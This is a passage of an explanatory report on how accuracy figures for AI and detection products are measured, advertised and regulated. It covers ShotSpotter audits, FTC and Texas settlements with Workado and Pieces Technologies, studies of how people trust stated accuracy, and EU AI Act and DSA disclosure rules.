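|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics, all customers, 2022 | 270,367 | No error that a customer reported and the company accepted | 97.6% |
| City Controller, Pittsburgh, 2018–2023 | not given | A "productive" result | 63% |
| Brooklyn Defender Services, New York, 2015–2024 | 75,266 | Confirmed shooting | 16.6% |
| New York City Comptroller, June 2023 | 940 | Confirmed shooting | 13% |
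| Matthews and colleagues, Chicago, 2020 to mid-2021 | 50,176 | Evidence of a gun crime | 9% |

Pittsburgh's figure is high because the auditors counted an alert as productive even when officers decided no report was needed. Only about 17 percent of alerts led to a report or an arrest, close to the share of confirmed shootings in New York. Officers classed 25 percent of the alerts as unfounded. Unlike the other audits, the report includes emergency calls about gunfire as a baseline. Of those calls, 61 percent were productive and 24 percent unfounded, so ShotSpotter's alerts were about as reliable as calls from the public.

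SoundThinking (2024) responded to the New York audit by arguing that an unconfirmed alert is not a false alarm. Revolvers do not eject shell casings, casings from shots fired in a car may stay inside it, and some shooters pick up their casings to avoid being traced. Many shots hit nobody, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in the city go unreported.

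Of ShotSpotter's 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 (13 percent) as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not settle the other 771. The 13 percent should therefore not be read as ShotSpotter's accuracy, since the share of alerts that were real gunfire could be anywhere between 13 and 95 percent. But even if all 771 were gunshots, 5 percent of the alerts were false, ten times the advertised false-alert rate.

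The same argument undermines SoundThinking's own figure. If finding nothing at the scene does not prove a false alarm, officers who find nothing have no error to report, so the company counts the alert as correct. An auditor who counts the 771 unsettled alerts as failures and a vendor who counts them as successes are both substituting an assumption for missing data.

Other evidence suggests that a fair number of the unsettled alerts are false. Brooklyn Defender Services found that alerts in New York rise by 200 to 250 percent around July 4 and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, and that police confirm a smaller share of alerts at those times. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, though some people also fire guns to celebrate. The group also cites an analysis in Boston that traced 16 percent of alerts to common city sounds such as fireworks and backfiring vehicles.

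Testers could settle much of the dispute by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped this kind of validation. The company's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the charge that it has never published validation results. Besides accuracy, cities are paying for alerts to shootings that nobody reports. In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 produced no emergency call, so police might not have learned of them otherwise. Chicago has dropped ShotSpotter, but in November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*.

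### Facts that someone else records

Waymo's crash rates are the most informative of these records, partly because they need little interpretation. Police, insurers and other drivers can all check whether an airbag deployed. In face recognition, an identity check can show whether an alert was correct, but it doesn't reveal whom the system missed. For most gunshot alerts, as for many chatbot answers, nobody ever finds out whether they were correct.

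Crash records also use severity classes that Waymo did not define. Police distinguish serious injuries from minor ones whether or not a driverless car is involved, so Waymo can choose which classes to display but cannot easily change the boundaries between them. Chatbot companies, by contrast, usually define a "major" error themselves.

Driverless car operators in the US must also report their crashes to the federal government, so failing to report one breaks the rules. ShotSpotter's accuracy figure, by contrast, rises when false alarms go unreported, much as a service bot's resolution rate rises when customers leave without saying anything.

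However, that duty covers crashes, and the school-bus violations were discovered because the buses had their own cameras. Outside parties rarely record chatbot failures in this way.

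## Enforcement cases over advertised accuracy

A regulator can ask for the evidence behind an advertised accuracy figure even when nobody outside the company has recorded the product's failures. Three US cases from 2024 and 2025 concern a detector of AI-written text, a tool that summarizes hospital records and a weapons scanner. All three companies settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The cases also cannot show how common unsupported figures are, because regulators choose whom to investigate.

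### A score earned on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. It sold the detector mainly to marketers and other writers, some of whom wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, challenged the figure in 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model inside its detector nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. But Workado told customers that the detector had been trained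 on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it could also detect text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

The students tested the model on text they had not used for training, which is good practice, and published the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

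Workado advertised only the first result. The figure was apparently correct for academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. The training data probably explains much of the gap, since a model trained only on abstracts may learn signs of AI writing that are specific to abstracts.

In its April 2025 press release, the FTC compared the advertised 98 percent with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general text, and its head of consumer protection said the product did no better than a coin toss. But the two figures measure different things, because 98.3 percent is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model classified correctly, while 53.2 percent covers only the AI-written ones. A coin toss would also wrongly label half of human-written texts as AI-written, an error that the 53.2 percent doesn't measure.

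Suppose that half the texts in the non-academic test were human-written and that both results come from the same version of the model. The model must then have recognized 95.8 percent of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), and its accuracy in use would depend on what people submitted:

| Share of submitted texts written by AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

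No mix of non-academic texts would raise the detector's accuracy to 98.3 percent. The lowest figure applies to a marketer who submits only AI-written copy, and the complaint itself compares the detector to a coin toss for that use. In the first row, the detector would be right more than nine times out of ten, but it would miss almost half of the AI-written texts, and about two in five of the texts it flagged would be written by humans.

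Workado advertised one kind of error as a strength, promising on its website that the detector would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". Each such flag lowers the detector's accuracy as the complaint defines it.

### Competent and reliable evidence

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 21, 2025 settled the case. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing. It may now make claims, express or implied, about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them.

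The order defines this as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, and their profession must generally accept such work as accurate and reliable. Workado needs scientific evidence wherever professionals would expect it. The evidence must also be sufficient in quantity and quality, and recent enough, when judged in light of all the relevant evidence.

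This standard sets no sample size, so the evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes far more test cases to support than "about 75 percent accurate". Workado must also have the evidence each time it repeats a claim. If newer language models produce text that the detector fails to identify, an old score may no longer be adequate support.

Workado must keep its test data and a record of:

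- how much of the data belongs to each class, such as human or AI-written
- what it did to keep training data out of the test
- why the data suit the expected uses of the product, including why the mix is appropriate
- its statistical analyses, including tables of each kind of right and wrong verdict.

The third record addresses the original fault, because Workado could hardly have explained why research abstracts were a suitable test for a detector of marketing copy. The fourth would let an inspector distinguish missed AI text from human writing wrongly flagged as AI.

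However, customers may not see any of this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "Public Statement". Two advocacy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked the FTC to require third-party testing, and the first also asked it to make Workado publish its detector's efficacy. The FTC declined, replying that the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint and that a company's evidence may include independent tests.

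Workado must email its subscribers a prescribed notice about the settlement. The notice includes the FTC's allegation that the company lacked proof for its 98 percent claim, but not the detector's actual accuracy. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

### One severe error in 100,000

Outsiders could check Workado's figure because the students had published their results. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patient records, advertised figures based on internal reviews. It claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed the definitions of "severe" and "critical" to know what the second figure added.

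Pieces Technologies (2023) made a much weaker claim in an earlier press release marking its first million summaries. The release gave the hallucination rate as "<.001" at the top and the severe hallucination rate as less than 0.1 percent further down. The two figures match if .001 is a proportion, because that equals 0.1 percent. The company later advertised 0.001 *percent*, a limit 100 times as strict. The product may have improved, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling quickly and would soon be below one in a million. It is also possible that someone added a percent sign to the old number.

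The software had written more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. For 5.4 million summaries, the older limit would allow up to 5,400 severe errors and the newer one up to 54.

Both limits also apply per summary rather than per patient. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.1 percent per summary would mean that 1.4 percent of patients had a severe error in at least one summary.

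A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces checks randomly selected summaries for severe errors. A second AI compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the errors are severe, and corrects them.

If physicians see only the summaries the AI flags, the count of severe errors is a minimum. Suppose Pieces samples 300,000 summaries and physicians confirm two severe errors, a rate of 0.67 per 100,000. If the AI catches only half of such errors, the true rate is 1.33 per 100,000, which is above the advertised limit. If the AI flagged nothing, the measured rate would be zero. Pieces could estimate how many errors its AI misses by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many it flags.

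It is also unclear from the description whether an error still counts toward the rate if a physician corrects it. The error rate in the AI's drafts could differ widely from the rate in the summaries hospitals receive.

The definition of "severe" may matter even more. Based on the study by Asgari and colleagues, a 30-sentence consultation note has a roughly 18 percent chance of containing a major invention, which is about 18,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The systems and tasks were different, and physicians correct some of Pieces' summaries, but a gap that large suggests that "severe" meant something much narrower than "major", or that the search missed many errors. Some news reports omitted the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* describes the claim as an "error rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

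### What Texas obtained

The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In September 2024 his office announced that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so it is unclear whether it found that the product made more errors than Pieces had advertised or only that the company had too little evidence for its claim.

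The settlement took the form of an "assurance of voluntary compliance". If Pieces advertises a metric, it must define the metric and disclose how it calculated it. Whether or not it advertises one, it must tell customers about:

- the kinds of data and models behind its products
- what the products are for
- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients
- uses that are known to be harmful or could be.

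The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid none.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it says does not mention the safety of its products. It also told The HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide system exists for classifying the risk of hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. This is a fair defense against a charge of departing from a standard. But without a common definition, customers depend entirely on the company's own definition, so it is more important that the company publish it.

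The two settlements leave opposite gaps. Texas requires Pieces to explain its figures to customers, while the FTC requires Workado to have good evidence but not to show it to them. Either company can also comply by advertising no figure at all, as Workado has said it is doing for now. That protects customers from a misleading figure but doesn't tell them how often the product fails.

### Weapons scanners in schools

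The FTC sued Evolv, which makes AI-based security scanners, in November 2024, alleging that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. One failure in the complaint occurred in October 2022, when a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

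That case did not depend on a single accuracy percentage, and schools would have learned little from one, because hardly anyone who walks through a scanner carries a weapon. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 people do. One scanner misses all ten and stops 5,000 people with harmless items, while another catches all ten and stops 10,000 people with harmless items. The first is 94.99 percent accurate and the second 90 percent, so a school that chose by accuracy would buy the scanner that missed every weapon.

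### Can a true average deceive?

In its complaint against Workado, the FTC alleged that the 98 percent accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked support for it at the time. Neither legal standard sets a minimum accuracy. Workado could probably have lawfully sold the same detector as "up to 74.5 percent accurate on general text" if it had explained how the accuracy was measured.

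Workado allegedly used a score from its best slice to describe the whole product. An enforcement case is harder to make when a company publishes a true average that hides its worst slice. The maker of the assistant in the invented query log could prove that 98.63 percent of its answers are right, even though one in five of its answers about medicine doses is wrong.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. If the company advertised the 98.63 percent figure to patients who manage several medicines, they would assume it covers questions about doses. The claim would mislead them in much the same way as Workado's, even though the number is correct. The argument is weaker for an advertisement for a general assistant, because people know that an average covers better and worse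 cases. Every average leaves out the results for particular kinds of cases, so a rule that made all such omissions deceptive would make it impossible to advertise any average.

In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a company's failure to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out of its gasoline tractors when they loosened the fuel cap. Serious accidents were known to have involved about a dozen of some 1.3 million tractors, or less than 0.001 percent. The FTC distinguished between telling a half-truth, which is deceptive, and saying nothing about a risk, which usually isn't. It found that the company's silence was not deceptive, partly because accidents were so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. But it found the silence unfair, a separate violation that applies when a practice causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid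 and the benefits do not outweigh the harm.

A company that advertises an accuracy figure has made a claim about how often its product fails, so omitting the cases where failures are dangerous is closer to a half-truth than the tractor maker's silence was. Unfairness may still be the better legal basis for tail failures, since it considers how serious the harm is as well as what customers believe. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC to find Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, but the FTC declined, saying that the existing allegations suited the conduct.

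Requiring evidence only for the claims a company makes can also discourage it from looking for slices where its product does badly. If the assistant's maker never measured dose questions separately, it would have no result that undercut its 98.63 percent figure. The Workado order partly counters this incentive by requiring the company to consider all relevant evidence, including other people's tests, and to keep any complaints or studies that call its claims into question. But the order applies only to Workado and those acting with it, and it doesn't specify which slices they must test.

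## Experiments on how people read accuracy figures

A correct average can mislead readers, depending on how they use it. Regulators have to infer that use from the claim and its likely audience, but researchers can measure it by showing people different accuracy figures and counting how often they then follow a model's advice.

### Accuracy as stated and as experienced

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran three experiments for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), using US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. After 20 dates, they saw their own score and the model's.

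| Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of the stated figure on the last 20 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60, 70, 90 or 95% | 80% | Weaker than before, but detectable |
| 757 | 60 or 90% | 55 or 100% | Not detectable at 55%, clear at 100% |
| 1,042 | 50 or 90% | 55, 80 or 100% | Detectable at all three levels |

In the first experiment, the model made the same predictions for everyone, so any difference between the accuracy groups came from the stated figure. The effect was small. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that participants ended up agreeing with the model about 75 percent of the time if they saw no figure or one of 60 or 70 percent, and about 80 percent of the time if they saw 90 or 95 percent, a difference of one prediction in 20. The stated figure explained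 3.6 percent of the variation in agreement before participants saw the scores and 0.7 percent afterward.

The 95 percent figure overstated the model's accuracy on these dates, but it probably improved people's predictions. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched the model's accuracy in the first half, so most would have done better by following it more often. An inflated figure does harm when it leads people to follow a model that is less accurate than they are.

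Agreement with the model also rose after people saw the scores, even among those who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90 percent that got only 55 percent right. Trust in that model did not rise significantly, even among people who had scored lower than it did.

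Seeing 20 predictions can correct a badly inflated average, but it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Twenty predictions reveal even less about rare failures, because someone who tries the assistant in the invented query log 20 times has about a 4 percent chance of meeting a failure that affects 200 in 100,000 queries.

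He and colleagues had 281 people judge ten loan applications with advice from a system that was right on seven. Telling people that the system was 75 percent accurate did not change how often they followed it, which fits the earlier result that a stated accuracy of 70 percent had much the same effect as no figure. Participants got only 52 percent of the loans right, but would have got 70 percent right by always following the system. The published error counts imply that they followed about 79 percent of its wrong recommendations and 65 percent of its right ones, probably because the wrong ones more often matched their own mistaken guesses.

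In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read that an AI was about 76 percent accurate raised their own accuracy from 37 percent to only 49.8 percent with its help. The reported statistics suggest the study had only about 27 participants.

### The model alone and the model in use

An advertised accuracy figure usually describes the model alone, but customers get the result they reach by using it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. On their own, the three chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The chatbots, which included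 GPT-4o, are now old, so these rates may have changed. But a company could have truthfully advertised the 94.9 percent, and patients would have learned almost nothing from it about their own chance of getting a right answer.

Training does not fully protect experts from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none.

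### Percentages, frequencies and denominators

Readers can more easily see how few of a grader's flags are real from counts (10 grave errors among about 1,010 flagged answers) than from percentages (a 0.01 percent error rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate). Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*. In a 1995 study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solved 46 percent of similar problems with natural frequencies and 16 percent with probabilities.

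Counts can also mislead, because people react to the number of cases and give too little weight to the total, which is called *denominator neglect*. Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Critics can exploit this by citing "tens of millions of wrong answers every hour" or "2,000 wrong doses", and vendors can exploit it by describing the same errors as "9 percent of answers" or "0.2 percent of queries".

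People find it hard to tell very small risks apart. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a 1 in 100 risk at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a 1 in 900 risk at 3.1. Adding an analogy about drawing a ball from a jar lowered both ratings by a full point, so it reassured people without helping them distinguish the risks. In another experiment, analogies helped only people who were good with numbers to distinguish risks of 1 in 110, 1 in 770 and 1 in 5,390. A hospital manager might therefore see little difference between severe error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the two limits that Pieces Technologies published at different times.

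These findings come mostly from research on medical risks. Yin et al. and He et al. stated AI accuracy only as a percentage, so we can only infer that natural frequencies would help buyers of AI products. He et al. also tested analogies, such as comparing their loan system's accuracy to that of weather forecasts. People who saw an analogy got 48 percent of the loans right, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the accuracy figure.

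### When readers get more than an average

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a simulated market in which people could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, enough to offset the effect of doubling the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

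Some participants in that hardest market also saw a score for data quality, which indicated how well a system would do on new cases. They avoided the poor systems, but handed only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. Their results were about 20 percent worse than if they had delegated every decision. People can evidently use a second figure, but it did not eliminate their reluctance to rely on good systems.

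The data quality score still described a whole system. The most relevant evidence on slices, or subsets of a system's inputs, is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, summarized in a review by Blanchard and colleagues. People who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it in all three kinds of task tested. The review found no study that varied the subject matter to see whether people check high-risk answers more carefully.

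*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The study gave 420 US physicians a written case with advice from an imaginary AI tool. Physicians deciding on a prescription trusted the tool slightly less than those deciding on a referral, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The physicians seem to have taken the higher stakes into account without a severity-weighted score. Giving them more information about the tool did not change their confidence or how effective they thought it was. Readers also care about the kind of error. Yin and colleagues cite a survey in which people judging whether a classifier was acceptable cared more about how many real cases it caught than about how many of its alerts were right.

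### One visible error against a good record

Research on *algorithm aversion* supports AI vendors' complaint that a few memorable failures distort the public's judgment of a product that usually works. According to Yin and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) and Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when its predictions are better than those of humans. In a simulated factory, an inspection system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people more readily excuse the same mistake in a human than in an algorithm.

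This reaction can lead people to make more errors. Suppose someone gets 5 percent of routine questions wrong without help, while the assistant gets 0.5 percent wrong. If they abandon it after its first error, they will make about 50 errors in their next 1,000 questions instead of 5. News coverage can make the problem worse, because readers see a screenshot of a bizarre answer without the many ordinary answers that nobody shared, so they can't work out a failure rate.

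The evidence is not all on the vendors' side. Other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. A recent test with generative AI also found a milder response to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The last column below gives the bid that matches the tool's expected value if it keeps succeeding at the same rate:

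| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The expected value falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People undervalued the tool most when it was most accurate, as the vendors would predict, but they reacted too little to additional errors. The low bids may also reflect people's doubts about their own skill at writing the tool's instructions. Errors on easy diagrams, which make an AI look foolish, did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

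However, the experiment cannot settle the vendors' complaint. Every participant saw at least one error, so the effect of seeing a first error is unknown. Participants also saw the tool's overall error rate before bidding, whereas people who read about a failure in the news usually do not.

A failed diagram is also harmless. Someone who learns that the assistant has given a dangerously wrong dose has learned something they could not get from its 98.63 percent average. They can reasonably stop asking it about doses, but they have much less reason to stop asking it for film titles. Telling people where a product fails might help them make that distinction. In an experiment summarized in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Vendors who worry that users will overreact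 to errors therefore have their own reason to publish results by slice.

### "AI responses may include mistakes"

Many products carry the same general warning on every answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent of the time without it.

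The result is weaker than the title suggests, because the confidence interval for the share with the warning runs from about 8 to 32 percent. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only half the weight that people in earlier studies gave advice on average, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. A warning might have more effect on people who trust a chatbot too much.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it overall but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another, with 400 participants, a permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced excessive reliance in some settings but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

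A warning could even backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that one of 52 respondents trusted the AI more because of a disclaimer, taking it as a sign that the AI knew its limits. This is weak evidence, and the survey's main measure is doubtful because respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

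An identical warning on every answer doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, however it is worded. If such a warning led people to reject a random tenth of the assistant's answers, they would discard 72 right answers for every wrong one. That ratio would fall to four to one if the warning appeared only on dose answers.

### Who took part and what was at stake

Most of these experiments lasted one short session, and participants had little to lose. Yin and colleagues paid some people a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction, up to $4, and found that the bonus did not affect trust. They caution that higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might affect it. One session also cannot show how people respond to a warning they have seen hundreds of times, or whether trust recovers months after an error.

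Studies of professionals are fewer and have their own weaknesses. In 2023 and early 2024, Kim and colleagues invited 10,000 physicians to take a survey about what they would do in an imaginary case, and 420 took part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives some reason to think that results from the public carry over to other groups. Members of the public failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm 45.1 percent of the time, and people at West Point, the US military academy, failed to do so 44.4 percent of the time.

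All of these participants were deciding whether to follow a piece of advice. A hospital or police force instead decides whether to buy an AI product, and that one decision often affects thousands of people. It can ask the vendor for error counts and test the product on its own cases, but it may also rely on an advertised percentage before any of its staff have seen the product fail.

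## Disclosure rules in force and what they produce

A large hospital can refuse to buy a product until the vendor provides its error counts. Most buyers have less leverage, and the public has none, so several laws now require companies to disclose how well their AI products perform. These laws differ in who receives the figures and how much freedom companies have to choose which ones to report.

### Accuracy levels under the EU AI Act

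The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The category covers systems in listed fields such as education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as MRI scanners. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for. The Act does not set a metric or a minimum.

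The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report accuracy in two places. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The technical documentation, which the provider keeps for regulators, must also justify the choice of metrics and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the groups of people the system will be used on. In most cases the provider then judges for itself whether it complies.

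*What Article 15 actually asks for*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter for compliance staff, is partly right to describe the declared accuracy as a public commitment. The instructions are written for the organization that uses the system, not for the people it assesses, but the 2024 text also requires providers in most of the listed fields, except policing and migration, to file them in a public EU database.

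The freedom to choose a metric matters most when the thing a system looks for is rare, as with the weapons scanners. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If 2 in 1,000 of the moles examined were melanomas, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would score the same. But its *recall*, the share of melanomas it finds, would be zero. The Act doesn't require a provider to report recall or *precision*, the share of the app's alarms that are really melanomas. A provider may also combine the two in an F-score, which hides whether the app's main fault is missed cancers or false alarms.

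The Act has no severity classes either. A provider could count one missed melanoma as 50 false alarms, for example, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such ratio assumes a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency.

The documentation duty calls for separate results only for groups of people, which may not match the cases where a model is weakest. Results by group can also hide a weakness in a combination of groups. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men, and the app is 75 percent accurate for black women and 95 percent accurate for each of the other groups. The worst reported result is 85 percent whether the results are broken down by sex or by race.

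No one knows how providers will use this freedom, because the duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay gives standards bodies more time. The European Commission has asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the ten. Following such a standard will be voluntary, but once the EU has formally listed it, providers that follow it can presume they meet the matching legal duty.

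The accuracy standard is still a draft. It began as half of a document on accuracy and robustness, whose comment period closed on January 6, 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025). The committee has apparently split that document, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part. A companion part on logging reached public enquiry on May 28, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The quality management standard is further along. It came into force on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but it covers how a company organizes its work, not how often its product may fail.

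Even a finished accuracy standard may not make declarations comparable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers set acceptable error rates, because standards committees usually avoid value judgments and there is no scientific agreement on thresholds across such different uses. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but they were unsure whether anyone was developing them.

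### Error rates for automated moderation

Online platforms have been publishing figures under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) for several years. Article 15 requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use to moderate content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users must break these indicators down by official EU language. The law does not define accuracy or error, and a wrongly deleted holiday photo counts the same as a wrongly deleted warning about a crime.

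Platforms filled the gap with different measures of error. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine?*, TikTok defined its error rate as the share of removed videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal, and its accuracy as the share that stayed down. X reported how often it overturned suspensions of all kinds, which mixes decisions made by software with those made by people.

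TikTok's definition is at least clear, but it has the same flaw as ShotSpotter's accuracy figure, because it counts every removal as correct unless someone successfully disputes it. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 videos, 200 of them wrongly. If users appeal a tenth of the wrongful removals and win every appeal, the platform reinstates 20 videos and reports 98 percent accuracy, although the true figure is 80 percent. The calculation also leaves out harmful videos that the software never removed.

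Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta was probably taking down more legitimate posts than before. But outsiders cannot calculate what share of its actions were wrong, because they don't know how many wronged users never appealed.

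Davy, a former data scientist on such systems at the design company Canva, says that platforms already calculate precision and recall for their own use. In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish both measures and warned against treating reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. When the Commission consulted on the DSA in 2020, it asked companies which metrics they already published, and the final law contains a very similar list. Davy calls the resulting accuracy information "essentially meaningless".

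Other parts of the reports were hard to compare too. Tech Policy Press' *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare* found that companies had read the law's definitions differently, which left data missing or incomplete. The reports for Google Search and Bing, the only two search engines in the largest category, differed widely in how they described the moderation each company did on its own initiative. Pinterest sorted its decisions into manual, automated and hybrid, while Google used "self-detection", "external detection" and "unknown detection". Amazon, Bing and Snapchat gave no such breakdown, according to Tech Policy Press.

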